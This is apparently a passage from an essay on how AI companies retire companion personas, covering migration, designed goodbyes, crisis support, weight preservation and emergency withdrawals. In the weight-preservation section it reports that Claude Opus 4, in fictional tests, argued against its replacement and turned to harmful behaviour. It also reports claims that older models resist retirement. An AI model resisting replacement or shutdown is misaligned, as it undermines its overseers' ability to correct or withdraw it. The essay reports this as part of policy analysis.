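Some people use their records to move a companion to another service. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote someone whose companion began on GPT and is now "running in Kindroid", a rival app. Another user managed only a partial "reincarnation" on Google's Gemini. A common file format for a character's description, instructions and memories would make such moves easier, though the new model might still behave differently. Chen, who rebuilt her Doubao agent on two other platforms, felt neither version was the same as the original. Others want no replacement, and Alcívar Ponce and colleagues mention research on users who avoided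 chatbots after one failed them.

Users who move a persona to another company take any dependence on it with them, and that company may be less careful. When a developer withdraws a persona because one of its traits is harmful, helping users recreate that trait elsewhere would defeat the purpose.

### A replacement with an adjustable tone

A company can instead help people make the new model feel more like the old one. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* advises users to try newer models as soon as the company announces a retirement, and to compare them on the conversations that matter most. Users can also let the new model search their past chats, and ask Claude to read their favorite conversations and write instructions for itself based on them. Anthropic admits that these methods "can only go so far".

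OpenAI added controls for warmth and enthusiasm before it retired GPT-4o. Few people were still using the old model by then, but that is weak evidence that the controls worked. Such controls are probably more useful to people who liked a certain style than to those attached to GPT-4o itself.

A warmer setting might also bring back some of the flattery that made the old model a problem, so a developer should test every setting for sycophancy, not just the default.

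### A designed goodbye

When Poonsiriwong and colleagues published their study in February 2026, no major companion platform had designed an ending for its users. In the posts they read, people who had chosen to leave a companion were more likely to move on without a long struggle. One person had set firm rules, including no "one last message" and no search for a replacement character.

The researchers drew mock-up screens to show how an app might encourage this kind of ending. The companion is a cloud, because clouds form and disperse. When a user has made progress with other people, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests ending the relationship with the companion. The companion then tells the user that they will keep what they have practised. A group ritual acknowledges that the companion mattered while stating that it was not real, and a final screen lists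 what the user has achieved.

When a company initiates the withdrawal, the researchers suggest running the old and new models side by side for a time, or adding a "sunset mode" that lets the companion talk about the coming change. They also want companies to assess how users will interpret an update before releasing it. A user who blames the company may believe that the real companion is still trapped behind a filter, and keep trying to rescue it.

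The researchers have not yet tested these designs. People who choose to leave a companion are probably readier to part with it than people whose company removes it, so a scripted goodbye may not give the second group the same relief. A farewell in the companion's own voice could make the loss feel more like a death. A plain message from the company avoids that risk, but some users will find it cold.

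### Support for people in distress

Kelly and colleagues propose extra help for users with suicidal thoughts, severe depression or a recent crisis. Where possible, the app would reduce its contact with these users more slowly, refer them to other services earlier and have a person check on them. It would offer everyone else at least quick access to a crisis line and a list of local services.

However, many people use these apps because they can't get a therapist. A plan that depends on human staff would fail where the need is greatest, so the researchers want automated safeguards that work without staff. These require the company to scan private conversations for signs of danger, and they will miss some people and wrongly flag others. A list of clinics is also of limited use to someone in a rural area where none has room.

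Even so, basic help is cheap, and a company can prepare it long in advance. In February 2023, the moderators of Replika's Reddit forum had to compile a list of suicide hotlines themselves.

### Keeping the weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models and of future models that it uses heavily inside the company. When it retires a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use and records any preferences about future models. It keeps the transcripts but does not promise to act on them.

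In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its own retirement. Its responses also included a request for more help for users who valued a particular model, and Anthropic responded by publishing a guide to changing models. After Claude Opus 3's responses included a request for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections", Anthropic set up a newsletter for its essays. Staff review the essays before posting them but do not edit them.

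Anthropic's reasons for the policy include the loss to users, the value of old models for research, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and it turned to harmful behaviour when testers left it no acceptable way to object. Anthropic hopes that a gentler form of retirement will give models less reason to resist, which would make future withdrawals safer, but it has not shown that this works.

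The policy has critics on opposite sides. The Decoder criticizes it in *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, and retirement interviews could indeed encourage users to see a shutdown as a death. Fiora Starlight (2026), writing on behalf of the research group Anima Labs in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, objects that companies still treat old models with disrespect. Starlight reports that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and that newer ones are less so, which Starlight suspects is an unhealthy adaptation. Models' statements about retirement are hard to interpret because their answers depend heavily on context, as Anthropic concedes about its own interviews.

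Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but that the larger task was still to find a practical way to keep old models accessible. To restore a persona fully, a company would also have to keep the persona's system prompt and memories, including years of private conversations.

OpenAI has made no comparable public promise about GPT-4o, despite the campaign for its weights. According to 量子位, one campaigner, BlueBeba, complained that OpenAI considered the model too outdated to offer but valuable enough to lock away forever.

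OpenAI could reasonably believe both. An old model may still reveal something to competitors, and publishing it would give up control permanently. When OpenAI delayed a different model in July 2025, one whose weights it planned to release, Aidan Clark of OpenAI wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). But neither concern applies to a promise to keep a private copy, which would cost OpenAI little and reveal nothing.

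Preserving a withdrawn model might cause emotional harm, though, because it gives people who are still trying to recover a companion a reason to keep hoping. This is a reason to tell users plainly that preservation does not mean the persona is coming back, but not a good reason to delete the model, which would end research on it.

### When the persona may be dangerous

Notice and legacy access ease grief by keeping the persona running, but if the persona is harming people, they also prolong the harm. Suppose a fault causes one serious injury for every million days of use. With 900,000 daily users, roughly the number GPT-4o had in January 2026, 15 days' notice would lead to 13 or 14 injuries and 90 days' notice to 81. If the rate were one in a billion, even 90 days would probably pass without an injury. Both rates are invented, but they illustrate why no single notice period suits every withdrawal.

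| Measure | Ordinary retirement | Urgent safety withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Months, with a fixed end date | An explanation on the day |
| Legacy access | For existing users, for a limited time | None for the public |
| Copies of conversations | Before and after the end date | Afterwards |
| Moving the persona | Help users do it | No help in recreating the harmful trait |
| Goodbye | Users choose when, before the end date | A prepared message from the company |
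| Support | Links and advice throughout | Immediate, with priority for people at high risk |
| Weights | Keep them | Keep them, with access only for research |

Many cases fall between these two. A developer may suspect a fault without knowing how serious it is, or may find that it affects only some users. The developer could stop new users from joining, block the most dangerous behaviour at once, and give users notice before making other changes.

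OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o worked in a similar way, though the company never described it as a step towards retirement. The routing may have reduced the harm during the months of legacy access. A company that does this should at least show users which model is answering, which OpenAI did not do.

### Limiting dependence before release

A developer will have fewer of these problems if fewer people become dependent on the persona. Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose making companions less human-like and presenting role-play as practice for real conversations. In their mock-ups, a label marks the role-play and an exit button stays visible. Kelly and colleagues propose that a mental health app give a lot of support at first and then gradually hand responsibility back to users, who would agree to this before they started.

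There is little evidence that such limits work. People who describe their companions in human terms also express more intense grief, but they may talk that way because they are attached. If so, showing the companion as a cloud would not help much. In the experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, a more engaging voice did not clearly make users respond with more feeling over four weeks.

The main objection is that the same features also help people. One person quoted by Poonsiriwong and colleagues said that a companion had helped them realise they were transgender and given them the confidence to come out. They then chose to end the relationship so that they could live more fully offline. A more distant companion might not have helped them, and a scheduled ending might have come too soon. The #keep4o community says that 75% of users reported that GPT-4o had increased their human connections.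 People campaigning to save a model are a poor sample of its users, but some of them may well be right that it helped them.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues accept that some users have no human companionship to return to, and that pushing them towards it could be paternalistic. Companies also have a commercial objection, because an app that encourages people to leave will lose subscribers.

Telling users at the start that a persona may change or end is easier to defend, because it doesn't take away anything they value. Kelly and colleagues worry that this warning could weaken the bond that makes a mental health app useful. But they also note that patients drop out of fixed-length psychotherapy less often than open-ended psychotherapy, so knowing about the end may not put people off.
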